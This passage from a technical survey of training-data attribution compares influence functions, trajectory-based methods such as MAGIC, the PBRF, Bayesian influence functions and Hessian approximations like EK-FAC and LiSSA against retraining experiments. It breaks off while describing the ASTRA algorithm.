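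Its influence on any query is the dot product of $v_m$ with the query gradient at the final weights. In place of each batch's Hessian, the method uses the sum of $g_z g_z^\top$ over the examples in the batch, where $g_z$ is an example's gradient at the time of its use. This is an "empirical" Fisher matrix, as in TRAK. With this substitution, the product becomes a sum over everything that the model sees afterwards:

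$$v_m = \eta_k\left[g_m - \sum_{t>k}\,\sum_{z \in B_t}\left(g_z^\top g_m\right) v_z\right]$$

$B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. Each later example reduces an earlier example's influence in proportion to the similarity of their gradients. Wang, Song and colleagues give the example of a text on quantum computing seen early in training, which loses influence if the model later trains on many similar texts but keeps it if few follow.

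The software saves the gradients during training, then calculates the vectors in one pass from the last step to the first. To make this practical for large models, the method shortens the gradients by random projection and treats each layer separately. It also uses the equations for plain gradient descent even when the model was trained with Adam, which rescales every weight's step. On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of the Pile text collection, the method processed about 670 examples per second after training, compared with 42 for LoGra. It was faster because it reused the saved gradients, while LoGra has to compute every gradient again at the final weights. Both methods needed about 170 GB of disk space.

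In a test with a small network trained on handwritten digits, the researchers deleted single images, either from the last epoch alone or from every epoch, and retrained with everything else unchanged. Scores from data value embedding correlated strongly with the results in both cases, while scores from influence functions correlated only very weakly. Influence functions give an image the same score in either case, so they could not have done well in both.

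On Pythia, the average influence of a batch, adjusted for its learning rate, was very high for a short period at the start of training, then dropped for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. The researchers attribute the early peak to large gradients at the start, and the later rise to the fact that recent examples have fewer later examples to dilute their influence. These are estimates from an approximate method, and nobody checked them by removing the batches. They have some indirect support, because choosing training batches for their similarity to validation data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout, with less than a fifth of the computation for selection.

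### MAGIC: replaying the whole run

All these methods make some approximation along the training trajectory. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead computes the exact derivative of the final measurement with respect to each training example's weight. It differentiates through the real optimizer, without projections or a Hessian approximation. A derivative like this, taken with respect to a choice made before training, is called a metagradient.

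Like SGD-influence, the calculation runs backwards through training, but it covers the optimizer's whole state, which for Adam includes two running averages as well as the weights. It starts with the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final state. For each step, from last to first, it loads the state and the batch, differentiates that step to find each example's contribution, and carries the gradient back to the previous state. Each example's influence is the sum of its contributions across steps.

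The difficulty is having the states in reverse order. For GPT-2 small with Adam, each one takes about 1.5 GB. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this with an algorithm called REPLAY. If training is deterministic, the computer can recreate any state by restarting from an earlier one. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, divides that in the same way, and continues until it holds a short stretch of consecutive states to differentiate through. It deletes these and moves on to the stretch before. For $T$ steps,

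$$\text{states stored} \approx k\log_k T, \qquad \text{training runs} = 1 + \log_k T$$

With $k = 10$ and 1,000 steps, that is about 30 stored states instead of 1,000, and about four runs' worth of training steps.

In practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this was 15 minutes on one GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work across queries, while MAGIC starts again for each one. A large LDS test with 2,000 queries would take as much compute as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this by using sketching, a form of random compression, to estimate the influences on many queries together.

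An exact derivative is useful only if it changes slowly as the example weights change. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give metagradients that are infinite or don't help predict the effect of a change. They measure the problem by training at three equally spaced settings and comparing the slope between the first two with the slope between the last two. Small changes to training can fix it. For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root by which Adam divides, which keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The method then cannot measure the influence of the earliest data, which Wang, Song and colleagues estimate has some of the largest effects. Developers who want to use MAGIC should therefore plan for it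 before training, and people who download a finished model cannot use it unless they can reproduce the run.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions. In each setting they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and computed the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, where the existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, and the others did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also matched the size of the changes in loss, which the LDS does not measure. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were off by more than a factor of ten, so the researchers rescaled them to fit on the same plots.

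The scores fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%. Since the derivative is exact, this decline comes from the linear approximation. The same error makes unrolling give −1.25 instead of the true −1.57 in the three-number example. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no other linear predictor could do noticeably better for small removals.

### Predicting one run or the average of many

MAGIC's scores look twice as good as the 0.5 that careful final-weight estimates reach elsewhere, but the tests measure different things. The usual LDS averages the retrained models over several seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and ask how one particular model would have turned out if some examples had been missing from its batches. They justify the choice by splitting the expected error of a prediction $\hat{f}$ into two parts:

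$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{f} - f)^2\right] = \left(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The expectation is over seeds. The second part is seed noise, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed sets this noise to zero.

Without a fixed seed, noise would hide the effects of such small removals. If individual effects roughly add up, removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10 instead of half produces about 25 times less variance between subsets. This raises Vary and colleagues' ratio of seed variance to subset variance from 3.43 to about 87. With one fresh seed for each retrained model, even a perfect prediction of the average over seeds would correlate with the results at only about 0.11, so a score of 0.96 is possible only because the seed is fixed. The older methods' score of 0.25 is equally specific to this test and is weak evidence of how well they predict averages.

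Ilyas and Engstrom consider predicting a single run harder than predicting the average over seeds. Someone who can predict every individual run can average those predictions, but a prediction of the average does not determine any one run. Averaging requires training a model and computing a metagradient for each seed. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on arithmetic and found that MAGIC's rankings of individual blocks of training text had correlations of at most 0.09 between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. If these models are typical, averaging matters a great deal.

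Whether to estimate a sample's influence in one training run or its average influence across runs depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know why a deployed model gave a strange answer needs the estimate for the run that produced that model, including the effects of chance. A developer deciding whether to buy a dataset for the next model needs the average, because that model will be trained with a new seed.

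## The view that final-weight methods measure something other than retraining

Supporters of final-weight methods and of trajectory-based methods usually both want to estimate what retraining without an example would produce. Other researchers argue that influence functions estimate a different quantity, and do so fairly well, so poor agreement with retraining does not make the estimates wrong. They developed this view in response to a run of discouraging test results.

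### The doubts of 2020 and a reply

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, which was small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the influence scores had a Spearman correlation with the measured effects of deleting flowers of 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay and 0.51 when it was not. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

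The correlation was lower for larger networks. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, it was 0.87 on the small network from Koh and Liang's experiment, 0.51 on LeNet, which has 44,000 weights, and 0.22 on ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. Switching off weight decay raised the correlation for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69, so weight decay does not reliably improve the estimates. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images.

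These tests measured an image's effect by deleting it and training the finished network for about 5 or 6% as long as the original training. On ImageNet, two more passes over the complete dataset lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of deleting one image, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence against influence functions. Basu and colleagues noticed the problem and suggested removing groups of images instead.

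Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. But they retrained only the top layer and froze the others, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression, so the result may not extend to influence computed over a whole network. They also objected to the Spearman correlation, because it was about 0.85 both for a network whose predicted effects matched the true ones and for one whose predicted effects clearly did not.

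Epifano and colleagues' most useful observation is that when they retrained after a deletion, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on handwritten digits. The fluctuation suggests that the network had left the minimum where it started. Accuracy still fell sharply on larger networks in their tests, and they could not say at what size the test procedure stops being reliable.

### Five differences from retraining

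Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into parts. They started from retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the number that an influence function produces in practice.

1. **Warm start.** Training begins at the finished weights instead of the original random ones, which matters if the loss has more than one minimum.
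2. **Damping.** The implied penalty on moving away from the finished weights stops the model from moving as far as the data would take it.
3. **Non-convergence.** When training stopped early, continuing without an example mostly shows the effect of continuing. The influence function leaves that effect out.
4. **Linearization.** The formula follows a straight line from a tiny change in the example's weight to a full deletion.
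5. **Solver error.** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

Bae and colleagues call the differences due to warm start, damping and non-convergence "gaps" because they change the quantity being estimated. Linearization and the solver cause errors in estimating that new quantity.

To measure the five gaps and errors, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the models' outputs after each change. They did this for logistic regression, small fully connected networks, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input), several image classifiers and a two-layer language model. In the neural networks, the gaps accounted for most of the disagreement, and the errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest of the five for the language model, which they trained for only ten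 epochs because it soon began to overfit. In logistic regression, all five were small.

More weight decay reduced every part of the disagreement, and more epochs reduced non-convergence. Heavier damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the gap caused by damping itself. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error and made retraining from a warm start a worse substitute for retraining from scratch.

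### The proximal Bregman response function

With the gaps removed from the list of errors, what remains is a definite target, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the weights at which training stopped, $u_i(\theta)$ for the network's outputs on example $i$, and $\ell_i(u)$ for the loss as a function of those outputs. The PBRF for deleting $z_m$ is the set of weights

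$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(u_i(\theta), u_i(\theta^s)\big) - \frac{1}{N}L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2\right]$$

where $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, the height of the loss above its tangent at the old outputs:

$$D_i(u, u^s) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(u^s) - \nabla \ell_i(u^s)^\top (u - u^s)$$

The divergence term penalizes changes to the network's outputs on the training data. For squared error and cross-entropy, it is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions in place of the true labels. The middle term raises the loss on $z_m$, and the last term keeps the weights close to their original values. The PBRF therefore describes a model that unlearns one example while otherwise changing as little as possible. The unfinished weights $\theta^s$ already minimize the objective without the middle term, so the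 PBRF does not include the effect of simply training for longer.

Near $\theta^s$, this objective has a convenient property. The Hessian of an ordinary training loss differs from the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ only by a term proportional to the slope of the loss in the outputs. The slope of $D_i$ at the old outputs is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the curvature is exactly $G + \lambda I$. The derivative of the PBRF then gives the usual estimate of the change in the weights:

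$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} - \theta^s \approx \frac{1}{N}(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)$$

Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix are exact for this target, although they are approximations when the target is retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on adjusting a language model's internal activations, justifies its damped Gauss-Newton scores this way. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the same target, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the target as a classical way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

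The training data 1, 2 and 6 make a simple test case. Suppose training stops after two steps, at $w = 2.25$. With squared error and no damping, deleting the 6 means minimizing

$$\frac{(w - 2.25)^2}{2} - \frac{(w-6)^2}{6}$$

which gives $w = 0.375$, a change of −1.875. The influence function predicts $(2.25 - 6)/3 = -1.25$. The difference is pure linearization error, and it is large because the 6 is a third of the data.

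Bae and colleagues used a tenth of the handwritten digits to compare influence functions with three kinds of measured effect. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
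| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The high agreement in the last column mainly confirms that the linearization and solver errors are small, because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF so that influence functions would be its derivative. Nobody trains models with the PBRF's objective, and Wei and colleagues object that it is non-standard and tailored to the method it is used to evaluate.

The column for retraining from scratch is also hard to interpret. Each retraining started from the original random weights, which removes the larger source of noise that Nguyen and colleagues identified, but an unstable training run can still turn a tiny difference into a large one. Correlations near zero could mean that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining, or that one run per deletion is too few to measure the effect of removing one digit.

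### How long a prediction holds

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how far into training a prediction stays accurate. They prove that influence functions do not need a convex loss. If the Hessian at the final weights is invertible and an example is slightly reweighted, there is a nearby point where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the final weights, and the formula gives the direction to that point. When training has reached a minimum, the nearby point is a minimum of the reweighted loss. But, as with Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem, retraining is not guaranteed to reach it.

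The more serious problem is that two runs with slightly different losses drift apart. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, their bound on the distance between the runs is

$$\|\theta_T(\varepsilon) - \theta_T(0)\| \leq C\varepsilon\, S\left(1 + e^{2AS}\right)$$

Here $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient vary. A linear estimate is valid only while the runs stay close, but the bound allows them to separate exponentially.

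Bounds like this are often far too pessimistic, so Schioppa and colleagues tested this one. They took a checkpoint of BERT, a language model being fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and one of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. From each, they continued training with and without extra weight on 16 examples, using the same batches in the same order. The models' parameters did separate exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. The fitted rate of separation also depended on ε, whereas a linear response would give the same rate for every ε.

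Schioppa and colleagues then reduced the weight of 32 training examples one at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 16 test examples, repeating the experiment nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high for the first few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high, and it declined steadily. They conclude that no influence method can predict more than a limited number of steps, and that testing one against retraining from scratch is a mistake.

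That claim is too strong for derivatives in general, because MAGIC's derivatives accurately predict the outcome of complete training runs once developers adjust the training routine. The exponential drift occurs in particular training set-ups, though apparently common ones.

A short horizon is still enough for some purposes. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions by finding the 50 training examples that most supported each one, changing their labels to the test input's correct label, and fine-tuning for at most 50 steps. On the film reviews, this worked much better than relabelling random examples with the wrongly predicted label. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

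### Further training as the reference

Wei and colleagues consider what can be measured with only the final model and its training data, the lowest level of access. Training the model further with and without an example shows how sensitive the finished model is to that example, though not how much it contributed during the original training. They propose this sensitivity as the reference measure, with two refinements.

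The final model has rarely converged, so it changes during further training even if no example is missing. They subtract that change. The result also depends on the order of the batches, so they average over seeds. With ξ for the random choices, $\theta_D(\xi)$ for the weights after further training on all the data, and $\theta_{D\setminus z_m}(\xi)$ for the weights after further training without the example, the reference score is

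$$a_m = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[f\big(z_q, \theta_{D\setminus z_m}(\xi)\big) - f\big(z_q, \theta_D(\xi)\big)\right]$$

Both of the main final-weight estimates follow from this definition if the weights move only a little. Let Δ be the movement away from the final weights. A Taylor expansion of the training loss, plus a penalty that keeps the movement small, turns further training into the problem of minimizing

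$$\nabla J^\top \Delta + \frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

Dropping the Hessian term gives $\Delta = -\nabla J/\lambda$. Leaving out $z_m$ changes $\nabla J$ by $-\nabla L(z_m)/N$, so the difference between the two runs is a plain dot product of gradients:

$$a_m \approx \frac{1}{N\lambda}\,\nabla f^\top \nabla L(z_m)$$

Keeping the Hessian gives a generalized influence function, in which $\Delta_D$ is the movement due to further training on all the data:

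$$a_m \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\left[\nabla L(z_m) + \nabla^2 L(z_m)\,\Delta_D\right]$$

At a minimum of the loss, $\Delta_D$ is zero and the formula reduces to the standard damped one. The derivation does not require a convex loss or a finished training run. Existing methods omit the term containing $\Delta_D$ even when training is unfinished, as Wei and colleagues did in their main experiments.

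Those experiments covered four tabular datasets with small fully connected networks, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, and SST-2, the film-review task, with BERT. They left out 100 examples, one at a time, on each tabular dataset and 50 on each of the others, and averaged over 100 seeds. For each query, they computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of reference scores and estimates. It equals 1 when the two vectors are proportional and, unlike a rank correlation, accounts for the scores' sizes and signs.

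On the tabular data, the gradient dot product agreed well with the reference at first, ranking among the best of the eight methods, but its agreement fell as further training continued. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA held steady or improved slightly but never reached the dot product's early peak. LiSSA was consistently worse with the true Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix. DataInf behaved almost exactly like the dot product, with a cosine similarity to it usually above 0.95, as expected from its weak correction for curvature. Agreement was much lower for every method on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and Wei and colleagues concede that it may not reflect any real similarity.

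The dot product leads early because, over a few steps, unrolling multiplies an example's gradient by nearly the same factor in every direction, so the example's effect is nearly proportional to its plain gradient. Curvature matters only later, once the steep directions have settled. Wei and colleagues used a fixed damping of 0.01 for conjugate gradients and LiSSA, which suits one length of further training better than others. They note that varying the damping would interpolate between the dot product and influence functions. None of this explains why influence functions failed to catch up later.

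When methods are judged against retraining from scratch, the order is usually reversed. For example, in Li and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, EK-FAC was far more accurate than the gradient dot product. The best method therefore depends on the reference and on how much further training the reference includes. Wei and colleagues don't recommend a specific amount.

Averaging over seeds brought the reference closer to the estimates in every setting, and 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the improvement. This may also partly explain why influence functions performed better here than in the single runs of Schioppa and colleagues, since drift that varies randomly between seeds partly cancels in an average.

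### A distribution of trained models

Another defence of influence functions keeps retraining as the target but treats its noise as central. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of models, and define an example's distributional influence as some measure of how much removing the example changes that distribution. The familiar measure is the difference in means, which the LDS already tests. Other options include the difference in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to pick training images whose removal should make a prediction vary less between runs, and retraining without those images confirmed that the prediction varied less.

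From this perspective, low correlation with leave-one-out retraining is to be expected, and they write that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy".

Their proof that unrolling converges to influence functions also gives a reason to expect influence functions to predict the shift without a convex loss. If the weights converge to a local minimum, then under certain conditions the predicted effect of deletion on the weights converges to

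$$\frac{1}{N}\left[H^{+}\nabla L(z_m, \theta) + r_{\text{flat}}\right]$$

The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and is zero in the flat ones. The remainder $r_{\text{flat}}$ lies entirely in the flat directions and depends on the history of the training run. Adding the influence-function shift to many independently trained models therefore gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining would produce, but it does not predict the result of any single retraining run.

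The conditions are weaker than convexity but still demanding. The learning rate must shrink towards zero at a suitable speed, and training must approach its minimum fast enough. The example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions at the minimum, or the example's effect would grow indefinitely. Nonzero curvatures must be bounded away from zero. In the nearly flat directions of a large network, training may never get near this limit.

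In a small network that predicts concrete strength, the agreement between unrolling and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The query's gradient had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the remaining disagreement hardly affected the predictions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a second result for an idealized model of training, in which the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution,

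$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-\beta J(\theta)}$$

As β grows, the probability concentrates on the model weights with the lowest loss. In that limit, no other smooth shift of the model weights turns the old distribution into the new one more accurately for a small enough change in an example's weight in the loss. The proof assumes that the example has the same loss at every global minimum, as it does, for instance, when all of them fit the training data perfectly.

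This argument weakens the case that influence functions measure something unrelated to retraining. If noise explains much of the mismatch, averaging over seeds should reveal agreement, and LDS tests do show moderate agreement. But fully deleting a sample or removing half the data can also change which minimum a run ends in, and a small shift of each existing model cannot capture that.

### Sampling near the final weights

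Instead of inverting a Hessian, it is possible to explore the loss around the final weights directly. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define a distribution that favours weights with a low training loss close to $\theta^s$:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_i L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2\right)$$

The strength γ of the pull towards the final weights plays the same role as damping. For this distribution, the derivative of the average measurement with respect to an example's weight is, up to its sign, a covariance. For removal,

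$$\text{influence}(z_m) \approx \mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_m, \theta),\, f(z_q, \theta)\big)$$

If the losses on the training example and the query tend to rise and fall together as the weights vary, removing the example should raise the query's loss. To estimate the covariance of the two losses, the software runs gradient descent from the final weights, with added random noise and a pull back towards them. It records the loss on every training example and query of interest at each sampled set of weights. The method needs no matrix inverse, and the distribution of weights it samples from exists whether or not training has converged.

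For the finished model of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with no pull, the distribution is a bell curve centred on 3 with a variance of 1/3. The covariance between the losses on the 6 and on a query of 2 is −1 + 1/18, or −0.94. The influence function gives −1, and the true change in the query's loss when the 6 is removed is −0.375. The extra 1/18 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the ordinary formula leaves out. It brings the estimate closer to the true change here, but both estimates still extrapolate from a tiny change.

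Kreer and colleagues tested the method against retraining on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, repeating the experiment five times. Its LDS roughly matched EK-FAC's. It was slightly lower when they scored larger sets of training images, by less than the margin of error, and slightly higher for smaller sets. Both methods did better than TRAK and gradient similarity, but EK-FAC was about five times faster than the sampling method on this small network. In a fine-tuning test with Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, the sampling method did worse than EK-FAC, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling well in language models.

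The method scales better with model size than EK-FAC. For the largest Pythia models timed, it scored 400 training texts against 18 queries about 100 times faster, and the same samples gave the influence of every individual token. Retraining models of this size to check accuracy would have taken too much compute, so the comparison covers only speed. It is also unsettled how to choose γ and the sampling temperature. Both help define the distribution, so changing either one changes what the method estimates.

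### Choosing a measure

The measures differ even in the example with three numbers. The table shows their results for deleting the 6 when the model stopped training after two steps, at $w = 2.25$.

| Measure | Procedure | Change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Start again from 0 and take two steps without the 6 | −1.42 |
| Further training, unadjusted | Continue to the minimum without the 6 | −0.75 |
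| Further training, adjusted | Subtract the change from continuing with the 6 | −1.50 |
| PBRF without damping | Raise the loss on the 6 while staying near the old outputs | −1.88 |
| Influence function | Extrapolate from the slope at 2.25 | −1.25 |
| Bayesian influence function with no pull | Covariance of $w$ with the loss on the 6 | −1.00 |

Anyone choosing data for a model they have not yet trained needs to know the effect of retraining, averaged over seeds. If consistency between runs matters, as it might for a medical classifier that a hospital retrains every year, they also need to know how the variance changes. None of the local measures can replace these retraining measurements without evidence that the two agree.

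Further training suits someone who has downloaded a finished model, or who plans to repair a deployed one with a few more steps. The amount of further training should match the planned repair, because the most accurate estimate depends on that amount. The PBRF is mainly useful to researchers who build influence estimators. It provides a target that doesn't depend on a fresh random start, so they can tell whether a better solver or curvature matrix has brought the estimate closer to that target. The Bayesian version makes most sense for a few queries on a large model, if the user can check the sampling.

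A local measure cannot establish how the model came to behave as it does. If the model learned a fact from an early text and thousands of later texts repeated that fact, further training without the early text would barely change the finished model.

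## Whether a more exact inverse Hessian gives more accurate influence scores

K-FAC, LiSSA and most of the other approximations estimate the same vector, the inverse Hessian times the query gradient. A closer estimate should give more accurate influence scores, but it will hardly help if most of the error comes from the influence formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has converged, and neither is usually true for deep networks.

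A more exact inverse Hessian may not give more accurate influence scores. Kreer and colleagues argue that deep networks have degenerate loss landscapes whose Hessians have no inverse, so there is no exact inverse to approximate. In 2022, Bae and colleagues broke down the disagreement between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining, and found that solver error was usually at least ten times smaller than the gaps due to warm starts, damping and unfinished training. K-FAC comes from optimization, where a less exact curvature matrix can work better. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which ignoring the curvature between layers made training converge better than using the full Gauss-Newton matrix did.

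Two groups tested the question in 2025 by computing influence with curvature matrices of different quality and comparing the results with retrained models.

### The cost of each approximation

Hong and colleagues used networks small enough to write out the full Hessian. They trained them to recognize handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images, with 1,617 images for training and 179 as queries. Across eight settings, they varied training length (10 to 1,000 epochs), number of layers (1 to 8) and layer width (16 to 128 units). In each setting they trained 5,000 networks, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data, and calculated the LDS of five influence functions that differed only in their curvature matrix.

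More exact matrices generally gave more accurate influence scores. From best to worst, the order was the true Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, its layer-by-layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences in accuracy shrank as training approached convergence. Adding layers lowered the LDS for every matrix, while changing the width had a smaller effect.

To measure how far each matrix $\hat{H}$ was from the Hessian, the researchers multiplied training gradients $v_i$ by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, which ought to return the original gradients:

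$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|H\hat{H}^{-1}v_i - v_i\|^2}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

They then divided the total rise in error from the Hessian to K-FAC, and the total fall in LDS, among the four approximation steps. The LDS figures are shares of the total fall, since each column adds up to 100, although they describe some of them as percentage points. The table gives the results for networks with eight layers of 16 units.

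| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS lost, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS lost, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS lost, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 2.6% | 19.4% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 26.3% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 58.1% | 24.0% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

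The negative entry means that EK-FAC scored slightly better than the exact blocks after 10 epochs, an exception to the general order. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of a smaller total than those in the earlier columns, so the 47% for the block step after 1,000 epochs is not necessarily a large loss.

Hong and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that most of the error and most of the lost accuracy come from K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC produced more than half of the error in five of the eight settings, but at most 46% of the lost LDS in any setting. After 10 epochs, most of the lost LDS came from replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, even though this added very little error.

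The error measure probably explains part of this mismatch. In the two-weight example with curvatures 100 and 1, the query gradient is (1, 1), the training gradient is (10, −1), and the exact influence is −0.9. Suppose one approximation puts the steep curvature at 10 instead of 100, and another puts the flat curvature at 10 instead of 1. Both give an influence of zero, so they are equally wrong, but the error measure is 80 for the first and 0.008 for the second. An approximation can therefore have almost no error by this measure and still get the influence badly wrong.

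As the network made fewer mistakes during training, the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops shrank sharply relative to the Hessian, which fits the theory. In deeper networks, that term was larger relative to the Hessian, the curvature between layers was much stronger, and K-FAC's eigenvectors, which EK-FAC keeps, matched the true ones less well.

The networks were tiny and fully connected, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks or transformers. The confidence intervals were widest for short training runs and deep networks, the setting that produced the 72% figure.

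The way Hong and colleagues inverted the matrices may also have made the Gauss-Newton matrix look worse than it does in ordinary use. They used no damping, because the same damping would affect each matrix differently, and discarded every eigenvalue within 0.0001 of zero. If a direction has a Gauss-Newton eigenvalue of 0.001 and a true curvature of −1, the undamped inverse multiplies the gradient along that direction by 1,000 instead of −1. A damping of 0.1 would reduce that factor to about 10. They did not vary the cutoff or compare it with damping, so the size of this effect is unknown.

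### LiSSA or EK-FAC

Larger networks rule out the full Hessian, and the practical choice is often between LiSSA, which improves as it runs, and EK-FAC, whose error is fixed. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* compares them by deriving a bound for each. With $M = I - \alpha(G + \lambda I)$, LiSSA's remaining error after $J$ steps on the full dataset is at most

$$\alpha\,\frac{\|M^{J+1}\|}{1 - \|M\|}\,\|v\|$$

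which falls slowly when the damped matrix has small eigenvalues. For EK-FAC, with $\Lambda$ for the true eigenvalues and $\Lambda^*$ for the fitted ones, the bound is

$$\left\|(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1} - (\Lambda^* + \lambda I)^{-1}\right\|\,\|v\|$$

The paper concludes that EK-FAC has a much smaller error on large models, but the derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the true eigenvectors. In that case its eigenvalues would also be correct, apart from sampling error, so the bound leaves out the error that comes from EK-FAC's approximate eigenvectors. In the networks of Hong and colleagues, replacing exact blocks with EK-FAC, which isolates this error, produced between 9% and 51% of the total error.

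The experiments in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* centre on finding bad labels. The researchers changed 10% of the labels in four image datasets, trained networks ranging from a small convolutional model to a vision transformer, and ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss:

$$\nabla L(z_m)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m)$$

On unaltered handwritten digits, 16 of the 20 top-ranked images had wrong or ambiguous labels. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but it is a weak way to compare LiSSA with EK-FAC, because the score grows with the square of the gradient's length whichever inverse it uses.

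Some published comparisons have even found LiSSA less accurate than a plain dot product of gradients. Wang and colleagues note that this is odd, because EK-FAC only approximates what LiSSA tries to compute. LiSSA's iterations probably had not converged.

### ASTRA

ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's quick answer and then removes its error step by step. The update rule is LiSSA's with one extra factor:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + \alpha\,(P + \tilde{\lambda} I)^{-1}\left[v - (\tilde{G}_k + \lambda I)\,s_k\right]$$

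Here $P$ is EK-FAC's version of the Gauss-Newton matrix, $\tilde{G}_k$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a random batch, and $\tilde{\lambda}$ is the damping for $P$, which the researchers set equal to $\lambda$. The term in brackets is the remainder, the amount by which the current $s$ fails to satisfy $(G + \lambda I)s = v$. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Compute the EK-FAC factors once for the model.
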